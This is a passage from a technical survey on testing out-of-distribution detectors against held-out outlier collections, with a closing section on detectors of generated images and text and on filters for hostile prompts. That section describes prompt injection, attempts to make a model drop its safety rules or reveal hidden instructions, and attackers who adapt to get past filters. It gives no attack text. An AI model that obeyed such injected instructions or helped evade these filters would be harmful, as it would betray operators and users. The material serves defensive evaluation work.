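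They checked whether the scheme found the same statistically significant differences between detectors as a reference evaluation, and agreement was 9.86 out of 10. This supports using the scheme to compare detectors on a given pair of datasets, but outlier classes in different folds still come from the same collection. In one of their pairs, CIFAR-10 is the source and TinyImagenet supplies the outliers, so a detector could learn traces of resizing from the training folds and find the same traces in the test fold. Grouping outliers by collection instead of by class removes this problem.

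### Reporting the worst collection beside the mean

Suppose a developer sets two detectors to accept 95% of source inputs and tests them on five unseen collections. The table gives invented figures for the share of outliers each detector rejects.

| Outlier collection | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 80% | 100% |
| Faces | 82% | 100% |
| Textures | 78% | 99% |
| Printed text | 81% | 98% |
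| Black frames from a covered camera | 79% | 3% |
| Mean | 80% | 80% |
| Worst | 78% | 3% |

The mean is the expected rejection rate only if the five kinds of outlier are equally common. If black frames make up 90% of the outliers in deployment and the other four kinds 2.5% each, detector A rejects 79% of them and detector B about 13%. For any mix of the five collections, the overall rate is a weighted average of the five results, so it cannot fall below the worst one. A developer who doesn't know the mix can use the worst result as a lower bound, apart from sampling error.

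The worst result can fall but never rise as the developer adds collections, so a fair comparison of two detectors needs the same list for both. It also depends partly on chance when the collections are small. If a detector's true rejection rate is 80% on each of 64 collections and the test uses 20 images from each, the chance that at least one collection will show 60% or less is about seven in eight. A table that lists every result with its number of images helps readers judge how much of the worst result may be due to chance.

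### Source classes among the outliers

A low score can also mean that the test images are not outliers. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the sets that researchers commonly use as outliers for ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes. They counted the images that showed an object from one of those classes, ignoring unclear cases.

| Outlier set | Images showing a source class |
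|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap is clear from the class names. For instance, Places has a "hayfield" class and ImageNet has a "hay" class. In other cases, the picture happens to contain a source object, such as a zebra among the "striped" textures or a plate beside a table knife.

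Contamination limits the AUROC a detector can reach. If a detector ranks every true outlier in SSB-hard below every source image but cannot distinguish the source images hidden in SSB-hard from other source images, its AUROC is 58.4% × 1 + 41.6% × 0.5, or about 79%. The detector PLF reached 73.8% on SSB-hard after tuning on left-out classes, which is only about 5 points below that limit.

Contamination can also penalise the better model. One test image shows a flying fox, which is a true outlier, with oranges in the background. A Vision Transformer recognised the oranges with enough confidence that the detector accepted the image, which counts as an error. The weaker ResNet-50 classified the animal as a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was so low that the detector rejected the image, and this was scored as correct. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from Species,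 FPR95 improved by 33.2% for the Mahalanobis distance and by 25.6% for the softmax threshold, so contamination had hidden part of the difference between the two methods.

This definition is strict, since a single source object in the background is enough to make an image familiar. A developer who only cares about the main subject might want the flying fox rejected. But a hayfield contains hay, so the most contaminated sets would still be contaminated under any reasonable definition.

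To replace these sets, they built NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", which contains 5,879 images in 64 classes. They looked at every image themselves and removed any that showed an object from the 1,000 source classes, or that they were unsure about. They displayed a Vision Transformer's five best guesses with each image to help them remember the source classes. They chose the NINCO classes for variety and difficulty rather than at random, so a detector's average result on NINCO does not estimate its error rate in use.

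The best detector on NINCO by average FPR95 was the Mahalanobis distance with a pretrained Vision Transformer. But it accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which it often confused with sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which it confused with bagels. The photographs contain enough information to distinguish the fur seals from sea lions, since a Vision Transformer trained on more categories labelled 92% of them as fur seals. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend publishing the result for each class so that readers can look up the kinds of outlier that matter to them.

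### Synthetic unit tests

Natural photographs don't include some inputs that a broken camera can easily produce. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore added 17 kinds of simple synthetic image, called unit tests, with 400 images each. They suggest counting a test as failed if the detector accepts more than 10% of its images, and reporting the number of failed tests separately from the average.

The next table shows the share of images accepted in four of the tests. Both networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The ViM detector combines the logits with the part of an image's features that lies outside the main directions of the source data.

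| Network | Detector | Black | White | Grey | Assorted single colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer | Softmax threshold | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Vision Transformer | ViM | 0% | 100% | 46% | 0.5% |
| Vision Transformer | Mahalanobis | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt | Softmax threshold | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt | ViM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.5% |
| ConvNeXt | Mahalanobis | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.8% |

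With ConvNeXt, both ViM and the Mahalanobis distance reject nearly all single-colour images but accept every black one. Detectors that did well on natural photographs were often among the worst on these unit tests. ViM, the Mahalanobis distance and a variant of it each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks. Passing is weak evidence that a detector is good, as the plain softmax threshold shows, but a failure on black images is a specific fault that a developer can act on.

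### Separating new content from changed style

Even a clean test set may differ from the source in both content and style, and then readers cannot tell from the score which difference the detector responded to. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) built ImageNet-OOD, a test set that differs from the source mainly in content. They took its images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that also contains the 1,000 source classes, so the test and source images were collected by the same process.

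Yang and colleagues spent most of their effort removing ambiguous classes. They dropped every class that contains a source class or belongs to one, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream. They also dropped all living things because the category tree leaves out some relationships between them, such as cattle being herbivores. They then spent 20 hours choosing classes that a person can tell apart from the source classes by eye. This ruled out violas, which look too much like the violins in ImageNet. After a final six-hour check for mislabelled images, the set had 31,807 images in 637 classes.

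They compared nine detectors on 13 networks. The table gives the average AUROC for four of the detectors. In the last column, the familiar images come from ImageNet-R, which shows source classes in other styles, such as drawings and sculptures.

| Detector | ImageNet photographs against OpenImage-O | ImageNet photographs against ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax threshold | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% |
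| Highest logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% |
| ASH | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% |

The newer detectors beat the softmax threshold by 3.3 to 5.5 points on OpenImage-O. On ImageNet-OOD, the best gain among all nine detectors was 0.9 points, and ASH did slightly worse than the threshold. In the last column, every detector is below chance, which means it usually scores a drawing of a familiar object as more of an outlier than a photograph of a new object.

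Yang and colleagues also zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich. The classifier remained 98% confident that it was an ostrich. ViM had scored the original photograph higher than nearly all ImageNet-OOD images, but it scored the zoomed version higher than only 61.6% of them. They then ran detectors on networks with random weights. No image is familiar to such a network, so the AUROC should be 50%. It was near 50% for ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors scored blurred images as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar.

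Whether a detector should reject a drawing of an ostrich depends on the application. If a developer wants to catch any change in the input, sensitivity to style is useful, and OpenImage-O may be the better test. If the aim is to find new classes, a high score on OpenImage-O can be misleading. ImageNet-OOD leaves out all animals and plants, but some of the worst failures on NINCO were animals, so the two sets are best used together.

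### When a source class becomes the test outlier

Near outliers are hard to find, so a developer may relabel one of the source classes as the outlier class but forget to remove it from training. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) describes an example from a benchmark of scanned documents. With memos as the outliers, a detector had an AUROC of 32.6%. The underlying model had trained on memos, and the detector had used them as examples of familiar documents, so it was correct to accept them. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the model, the same detector reached 91.1%.

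Balachandran turned this into a diagnostic that uses the trained network's features. The auditor trains a linear classifier on labelled examples to separate the source data from the suspected outliers, then runs two detectors fitted only to source data, one based on Mahalanobis distance and the other on nearest neighbours. If the classifier's AUROC is at least 95% and the better detector's is below 65%, the outlier class has probably leaked. In that case, the network learned to separate that class from the others, which makes the task easy with labels. The detectors perform poorly because, without labels, the class appears in the middle of the familiar data.

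In a controlled trial on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the diagnostic flagged 18 of 20 leaked settings (90% sensitivity, 95% interval 70% to 97%) and cleared 31 of 32 clean ones (97% specificity, 95% interval 84% to 99%). These intervals may be too narrow for general use because all 52 settings reuse the same four networks. Both misses involved the CIFAR-10 class "cat". The false alarm came from a CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 as the outliers, a pair that is hard even without a leak.

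Even with these rates, a flag needs a second check. If 5% of test sets had such a leak, then out of 1,000 sets the diagnostic would flag 45 of the 50 leaked ones and about 30 of the 950 clean ones, so two flags in five would be false. The second check is to refit the detector without the suspected class, leaving the network unchanged. In the 20 matched comparisons, this raised the best AUROC from 25–78% to 81–100%. Balachandran also examined 24 standard pairs of image sets and got only one flag, the known false alarm, so such leaks are probably rare in benchmarks that take their outliers from a separate dataset.

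The diagnostic cannot detect the opposite leak, where test outliers appear among the training outliers, because that leak raises the score instead of lowering it. A developer has to look for it by comparing the images and tracing where each collection came from.

### Searching for outliers that a detector accepts

A fixed test set contains only some of the possible variations of each outlier. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) search for the variations that a detector most confidently rates as familiar. They do this by choosing z, a short list of numbers that a generator g turns into an image. One generator moves, turns or stretches an existing outlier and takes five numbers. Another changes the outlier's colours and takes four. A third is an image-generating network trained on the outlier set and takes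 64.

The search takes random steps through the possible values of z and visits each in proportion to

exp(s(g(z)) / T)

Here s is the detector's score, higher for more familiar images, and T controls how strongly the search favours high scores. The search always accepts a step that raises the score and sometimes accepts one that lowers it, so it can escape from a region where every small change lowers the score. After 2,000 steps, Yoon and colleagues keep the image with the highest score. They repeat this 5,000 times and compute the AUROC of CIFAR-10 photographs against the images they kept.

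| Detector | House numbers, unchanged | Moved, turned or stretched | Recoloured | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 99.7% | 75.1% | 95.3% | 62.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 99.3% | 74.7% | 48.4% | 16.9% |
| CSI | 99.8% | 94.0% | 99.2% | 89.3% |

The three detectors perform almost equally well on unchanged house numbers. When the images are altered, the Mahalanobis detector's performance falls furthest, mainly because it accepts pink and cyan pictures. Some of its settings had been tuned on other images from the same outlier set. Yoon and colleagues think CSI resists these alterations because it learns its features from similarly altered copies of the source images. CSI did much worse on generated faces, with an AUROC of 48.4%. Outlier exposure and CSI could each reject the worst cases found for the other, so a developer has to repeat the search for each detector.

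These figures do not estimate how often a detector fails. If one variation in a thousand fools it, even 2,000 random tries would find one 86% of the time, and a guided search should do better. A search is most useful for finding a specific weakness to fix. But it stays close to the outliers it starts from, so recolouring house numbers will not show how a detector handles X-rays.

### How far rankings depend on the model and the outliers

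Many published comparisons use one trained network per source. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different methods. Their eight outlier sets fall into four categories: near, far, extreme (handwritten digits and pictures of clothes) and synthetic.

The category of outlier explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of network and detector explained another 21%, far more than either the network or the detector did alone. Without the near outliers, which are hard for every detector, the pairing's share rose to 33%. SCALE had the best average rank of the 21 detectors, but it came only about fifth on a typical network. Several detectors, including SCALE, were at or near their best on the standard ResNet-50, which their designers had probably used to develop them.

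Krumpl and colleagues call for tests on many networks, which is sensible for anyone proposing a new detector. A developer with one system needs results for its network, and should treat a published ranking as a list of detectors to try.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, also found that which detectors perform best depends on the network's architecture and on how far the outliers are from the training data. They measured that distance with CLIP, a network that relates images to text, rather than judging it by eye. By this measure, images of house numbers are a moderate distance from the CIFAR datasets but far from TinyImagenet.

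A category of outlier can also be too coarse. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 detectors on seven benchmarks, including photographs of skin lesions with ink marks. The Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink. Detectors based on internal features lost an average of 7.1 points when the foreign object differed in colour from the lesions, and those based on confidence lost 1.5. Most detectors also did worse on dissimilar colours when the researchers recoloured one kind of object, colour charts, so other differences between the photographs cannot fully explain the effect.

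Anthony and colleagues also added small squares to chest X-rays and found that bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones. The model was trained to detect enlarged hearts, which appear bright. When they darkened the hearts in the training images, dark squares became easier to detect than bright ones. A test set labelled only "ink" would average over this effect, so it is worth recording attributes such as brightness and reporting results separately for each value. Missing such outliers matters in practice because the lesion classifier's accuracy was 9 points lower on images with black ink.

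### A step-by-step protocol

These findings suggest the following test for a detector trained or tuned on outliers.

1. Write down what the detector should reject, including whether familiar objects in an unfamiliar style count.
2. Gather outlier collections that arrived by different routes, both near and far. Merge any that share a parent collection, and note which ones the network saw in pretraining.
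3. Inspect a few hundred random images from each collection for source classes. If 400 images show none, the true share is probably below 0.75%. Then process source images and outliers in the same way.
4. Put one collection away until the end.
5. Rotate the others, so that training, tuning and testing always use different collections. Fix the threshold before scoring the test collection.
6. Repeat the rotation with several training runs of the network that will go into use.
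7. Run the synthetic unit tests and a search for accepted outliers, and report both separately.
8. Report the share of fresh source inputs accepted, the result and number of images for each collection, the mean and the worst. Give the score on held-out images from the training collections beside them, since the difference shows how much a two-dataset evaluation would have overrated the detector.
9. Open the last collection and test the final detector on it once.

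If a detector's worst result across the test collections is good, that supports the claim that it works on each of those collections and on any mixture of them. The worst result is also a fair basis for choosing between detectors on the tested network. A developer who retrains the network with a different method needs to run the test again.

The result does not give an error rate for outliers in general, because the developer picked the collections by hand. A longer list of collections would not give one either, since almost any single score misses some outlier distributions, as Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues also prove in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026).

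A good score is also a poor guide to how many rejections will be correct. Suppose a detector accepts 95% of source inputs and rejects 95% of outliers, and one input in a thousand is an outlier. Out of 100,000 inputs, it rejects 95 of the 100 outliers along with 4,995 source inputs, so fewer than one rejection in fifty is correct. That may be acceptable if a rejection only means taking a second photograph, but sending every rejected input to a specialist may be too expensive.

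## The same failure in detectors of generated images, generated text and hostile prompts

Some security filters are binary classifiers of the kind that did badly in OD-test. A website may use one to separate photographs from AI-generated images, and a company may use one to block prompts meant to misuse its language model. The acceptable inputs are D_s, and the developer's collection of fakes or attacks is D_v. Images from a new generator, or prompts that use a new kind of attack, are a D_t.

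### Detectors of generated images

In *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) examined a leading detector of the time, a ResNet-50 trained on 360,000 photographs and 360,000 images from ProGAN, one of a family of generators called GANs. The detector classified new photographs and new ProGAN images with 100% accuracy. The table shows its results on images from two other GANs, two diffusion models (which make an image by removing noise step by step) and an open-source version of DALL-E.

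| Generator in the test | Photographs accepted as real | Generated images caught |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 98.6% | 62.9% |
| GauGAN | 99.4% | 59.1% |
| Latent diffusion | 99.6% | 3.1% |
| Guided diffusion | 99.1% | 4.7% |
| DALL-E | 99.6% | 4.9% |

Balanced accuracy on the last three generators was about 52%, and nearly all the errors were generated images classified as real. Ojha and colleagues call the real class a "sink", because the classifier detects the traces of GANs and labels everything without them real. When they averaged the fine detail of 2,000 images from each generator, the GAN images showed a repeating pattern that was missing from the diffusion images and the photographs. This pattern is enough to separate the training sets, as colour is in the toy case of red circles and blue squares.

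A badly placed threshold explains only part of the failure. Even when Ojha and colleagues used the test images themselves to choose the best threshold for latent diffusion, accuracy rose only from 51% to 63%.

They did better with CLIP, a network pretrained on 400 million captioned images. They left its weights unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its features, again with ProGAN images as the fakes. Accuracy on the diffusion models and DALL-E averaged about 82%, compared with 53–58% for fully trained networks. Training all of CLIP's weights on the same images removed the advantage, so the gain did not come from the architecture alone.

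### Newer generators

Developers of later detectors reported accuracies above 95%, but *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025) found that performance drops sharply in practical settings. In *DailyBench*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested released detectors on seven generators from 2024 to 2026, including GPT-Image 2 and Nano Banana 2. Detectors that had a balanced accuracy of 91–96% on GenImage, a benchmark whose newest generator dates from 2022, fell to 52–79% on these newer generators.

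The CLIP detector of Ojha and colleagues, which had transferred well to the diffusion models of 2022, was among those tested. It still accepted about 99% of photographs as real, but it caught no more than 2.7% of the images from any of the seven generators.

Results also varied greatly between generators. A detector called ForgeLens caught 98.9% of the GPT-Image 2 images and none of those from Nano Banana 2. Each set has fewer than 300 generated images, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

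In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 released detectors on images they collected from 26 generators dating from 2025 and 2026. No detector had an accuracy above 55.4%, and three caught at most 0.2% of the generated images. The detectors' scores also separated generated images from real ones poorly, so a different threshold would not have made them accurate.

The obvious remedy is to retrain on newer fakes. Ding and colleagues retrained the detectors on 12,660 of their images, half of them generated, then tested the retrained detectors on the remaining images from the same generators and then on DailyBench. Each cell gives the share of photographs accepted, followed by the share of generated images caught.

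| Detector | Released version on AIGI-26 | Retrained, on AIGI-26 | Retrained, on DailyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTD | 96.3% / 3.7% | 76.4% / 97.8% | 9.9% / 94.0% |
| AIDE | 99.3% / 0.1% | 86.1% / 88.2% | 20.7% / 83.9% |
| LaDeDa | 99.6% / 1.7% | 85.2% / 81.0% | 67.0% / 36.9% |
| MAFDNet (new) | – | 89.7% / 87.3% | 74.3% / 65.3% |

Retraining worked well for the 26 generators, but on DailyBench LTD and AIDE now label most photographs as generated, the opposite of their earlier error. LTD would seem to have transferred almost perfectly if it were judged only by the share of generated images it caught.

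The photographs in both benchmarks come from the web collection LAION-Aesthetics, so their subjects are unlikely to be the main cause. Image size or processing may matter more. DailyBench's photographs average 512 × 512 pixels, while its generated images average 777 × 774.

Jiang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with one recent generator, Qwen-Image, as the source of fakes. Retraining raised LTD's balanced accuracy on their seven generators from 56.0% to 92.8%. Some of that gain may not carry over to other data, since one of the seven is a later version of Qwen-Image. On four collections of images from the web, the retrained LTD averaged only 59.7%. Another detector, B-Free, scored 91.8% on the seven generators and 54.5% on the web images. No retrained detector had a balanced accuracy above 63.2% on photographs in which a generator had changed only one part.

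### Image detectors that transfer well

Some recent detectors do much better. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity Prevails*, repeated the linear classifier experiment with newer pretrained networks, training on fakes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 only. A classifier using DINOv3 was 99.8% accurate on that generator and averaged 94.0% on four collections from social media and internet forums. The best specialised detector averaged 85.0% on those collections, and the others between 52% and 64%. The older DINOv2 reached only 63.6%, so a frozen network with a linear classifier is not enough.

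Zhou and colleagues think the newer networks do well because their pretraining data, gathered from the web, already contained many generated images. There is some support for this. Without any detector training, networks trained on recent captioned images matched generated images more closely to "AI generated" than to any other phrase in a list. Several older networks matched them most closely to words such as "portrait" or "urban".

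Zhou and colleagues also tested a version of DINOv3 pretrained only on satellite images. On one of the web collections, it accepted 94.8% of photographs but caught only 12.1% of generated images, while the ordinary version caught 89.5%. They take this as evidence that the network needs generated images in its pretraining data. However, the satellite version's pretraining data also lacked ordinary photographs, which could also explain the low detection rate. A network pretrained on web images from before modern generators would be a better control, but Zhou and colleagues consider fully controlled retraining computationally infeasible.

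If they are right, only the linear classifier was trained without images from the test generators, and the network beneath it may have been pretrained on many of them. The same doubt applied to ImageNet classifiers pretrained on the larger collection that supplied their test outliers. On nine newer generators, including commercial ones that Zhou and colleagues say were absent from the pretraining data, DINOv3's accuracy was lower, at 86.4%. The specialised detectors scored between 53% and 70%, so earlier exposure to the same generators probably doesn't fully explain DINOv3's advantage.

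Captions may add useful information that a linear classifier does not fully use. *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) compares DINOv3 with Perception Encoder, a network pretrained on images with captions. Perception Encoder's features separate real from generated images more clearly than DINOv3's, but a linear classifier trained on them does worse on images from the web. The paper proposes starting the classifier from the network's representation of the relevant words, then refining it on labelled images.

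Fine-tuning a pretrained network can destroy its advantage. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Perception Encoder on the Stable Diffusion images, its accuracy on Chameleon, a web collection, fell from 95.9% to 63.5%. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026) found in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* that fine-tuning can help if it stops at the right time. They saved several versions of DINOv3 during one pass through their training data and compared ways of choosing among them. The table gives the AUROC.

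| Version of DINOv3 | Familiar data | Five unseen generators |
|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| Fine-tuned to the end of the pass | 99.9% | 97.6% |
| Best version on familiar data | 99.9% | 95.0% |
| Best version on Chameleon | 99.9% | 99.7% |

The three fine-tuned versions are indistinguishable on familiar data, and choosing between them by that score gave the worst transfer. Chameleon had the same role as D_v in OD-test, and the unseen generators had the role of D_t. The version chosen using Chameleon also averaged 97.4% on 14 other unseen generators, with a lowest score of 90.0%. These figures are AUROCs, so they don't include any error in setting the threshold.

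### Detectors of machine-written text

Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, trained detectors on two collections of human and machine answers to questions. In one, ChatGPT wrote the machine answers, which covered several subjects. In the other, Mistral-7B wrote them, and the questions came from a single Reddit forum. Machine answers tend to be longer, so the researchers first paired each human answer with a machine answer within 20% of its length to keep detectors from relying on length alone.

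Five fine-tuned language models each had an AUROC of at least 99.4% on new answers from the collection they were trained on, but all of them did worse on the other collection. The two collections differ in both generator and subject matter, so the test cannot show which caused the drop. Baidya and colleagues conclude that no detector they tried generalises robustly to new generators and new domains at the same time.

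Other benchmarks change one thing at a time. One, MAGE, covers ten domains, including news summaries and restaurant reviews. *MD-ProTector* (2026) describes how testers train a separate detector for each domain, leaving that domain out of training and validation, and do the same for unseen language models. In *C-ReD* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, detectors are trained on text from seven models and tested on those seven plus Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A second C-ReD test keeps the generator fixed and moves the detector from one domain to four others, so any loss in performance comes from the change of domain.

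A change of topic alone can make a detector worse than guessing. *WaveDetect* (2026) reports that two trained detectors, RoBERTa and RADAR, averaged about 42% on topics left out of training, so they tended to rate human writing as more machine-like than machine writing. The suggested cause is overfitting to the vocabulary of the training topics. For example, a detector trained on casual forum posts might treat the formal wording of a human-written contract as a sign of a machine.

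The paper's own detector had an average AUROC of 95.6% on the same topics. It uses a language model to measure how the probability of the text rises and falls from word to word, and treats these values as a signal with a rhythm. The paper attributes the result to machine text keeping this rhythm whether it is about clinical trials or legal precedents. Some detectors that need no training on labelled text also did fairly well on average, but their scores dropped significantly on legal text.

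A detector can do better on an unseen source than on a familiar one. *HACo-Det* (2025) tested detectors that mark which words or sentences an AI wrote in a document coauthored with a human. Most detectors trained on text from the GPT-4o family did better on text from other models than on more text from that family. *HACo-Det* suggests that GPT-4o changes the human text more heavily, which may give a detector clearer examples to learn from. It also suggests that longer and more varied training texts help detectors transfer to new domains.

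### Filters for hostile prompts

A hostile prompt may ask a language model for harmful material, try to persuade it to ignore its safety rules, or carry instructions hidden in an email or web page that the model is processing. The last kind is called prompt injection. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 hostile and harmless prompts. The main detector was a logistic regression on the internal activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B as it read each prompt.

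The AUROC was 99.6% when the training and test data both included prompts from every dataset. It fell to 91.2% when Fomin left out one whole dataset at a time and pooled the results. With three other language models, the AUROC fell by between 8.0 and 16.5 points. The next table gives the accuracy for the six datasets that have their own test sets. Its two accuracy columns use different samples of each dataset.

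| Dataset | Share of hostile prompts | Dataset included in training | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |

The enron dataset consists of ordinary business emails. A detector trained on other emails from the dataset flagged fewer than 1% as hostile, while a detector trained without any enron emails flagged 17%. In use, the second detector would block about one in six of these harmless emails.

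Six of the datasets contain only hostile prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a classifier can label those prompts correctly by recognising which dataset they came from. The datasets are easy to tell apart, since a linear classifier using the same activations identified the correct one for 89% of prompts. This cannot be the only cause of the drop in accuracy, because accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on datasets with both kinds of prompt.

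Fomin tried seven remedies, and none closed the gap. One was to remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, which lowered accuracy on left-out datasets by 1.75 points. Removing random directions had almost no effect. This suggests that the directions that identify a dataset overlap with those that indicate a hostile prompt, so removing them also removes some of the information needed to detect hostile prompts.

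How well a detector transfers can depend on the language model as well as the dataset. With Llama-3.1-8B, the detector caught 98.9% of the prompt injections in InjecAgent, a dataset left out of training, but with the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B it caught none.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports nearly perfect transfer for a detector of attempts to make a language model reveal its operator's hidden instructions. Each test left one of four families of attack out of training, and on average the detector caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks with no false alarms. All four families have the same narrow aim, which may make them easier to recognise than the mixture of attacks in Fomin's datasets. The harmless test prompts were a random share of the same pool used for training, so the absence of false alarms is weak evidence about how the detector would treat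 harmless prompts from elsewhere.

Adding suitable training examples can also improve transfer. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), this raised accuracy on a test with attacks built from unseen templates from 80.6% to 97.6%. The classifier caught every attack, so the remaining errors were all false alarms. It may have learned to treat some attack formats as hostile in themselves, because the training data had no harmless prompts in those formats.

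A test also needs unfamiliar harmless prompts to measure how often a filter wrongly flags them. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses three fixed test sets from outside the training datasets. One pairs attacks with harmless prompts that closely resemble them, and another includes harmless prompts that are not meant to resemble attacks. Comparing results on these two sets can show whether a filter responds to what a prompt is meant to do or only to how it looks.

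### How filters differ from detectors of unfamiliar inputs

The inputs that a given security filter should reject share a property, whereas the outliers that an image classifier meets, such as a house number and a blank frame, may have nothing in common. Every generated image came from a generator, and every hostile prompt tries to make a model do something it should not. If the shared property leaves a consistent trace, a classifier can learn that trace from a few sources and recognise it in sources it was not trained on.

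The same difference means that a filter should not reject an input merely because it is unfamiliar. A photograph from a new phone and an email from an unknown company should both be accepted. A detector based on distance from the training data would tend to reject them, and so would a binary classifier that had switched from wrongly accepting inputs to wrongly rejecting them, as LTD did. Testing a filter therefore requires new sources of acceptable inputs as well as new sources of fakes or attacks.

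Both classes also change over time. New generators leave different traces, and new cameras, editing software and writing habits alter the photographs and text that people produce. A held-out score measures performance on the sources available at the time of the test, so Jiang and colleagues call their benchmark a snapshot.

### New sources and deliberate attacks

The tests above measure how a filter handles sources that weren't chosen to get past it. When images from a new generator pass a particular detector, that is usually a side effect of the company trying to make good images, whereas an attacker chooses inputs because they pass.

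This changes how to interpret an average detection rate. Suppose that a filter catches 98% of hostile prompts from a new dataset. If 100 people each send one such prompt, about two prompts get through. An attacker who needs only one success and can make 100 independent attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each result could do better. Even the worst result across all the test collections doesn't guarantee a minimum detection rate, because an attacker can create inputs unlike anything in them.

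Fomin makes the same distinction, warning that a filter with only a small loss on left-out datasets may still be vulnerable to attacks designed to get past it. Fomin also cites earlier work in which attackers defeated twelve recent defences by adapting to each one. Baidya and colleagues test for the two problems separately, using text from five unseen language models in one stage and text deliberately rewritten to seem human in another. More varied training sources may improve a poor result in the first stage. Retraining on the rewritten texts from the second stage would cover only the kinds of rewriting the testers thought of, and an attacker can adapt to the retrained detector.
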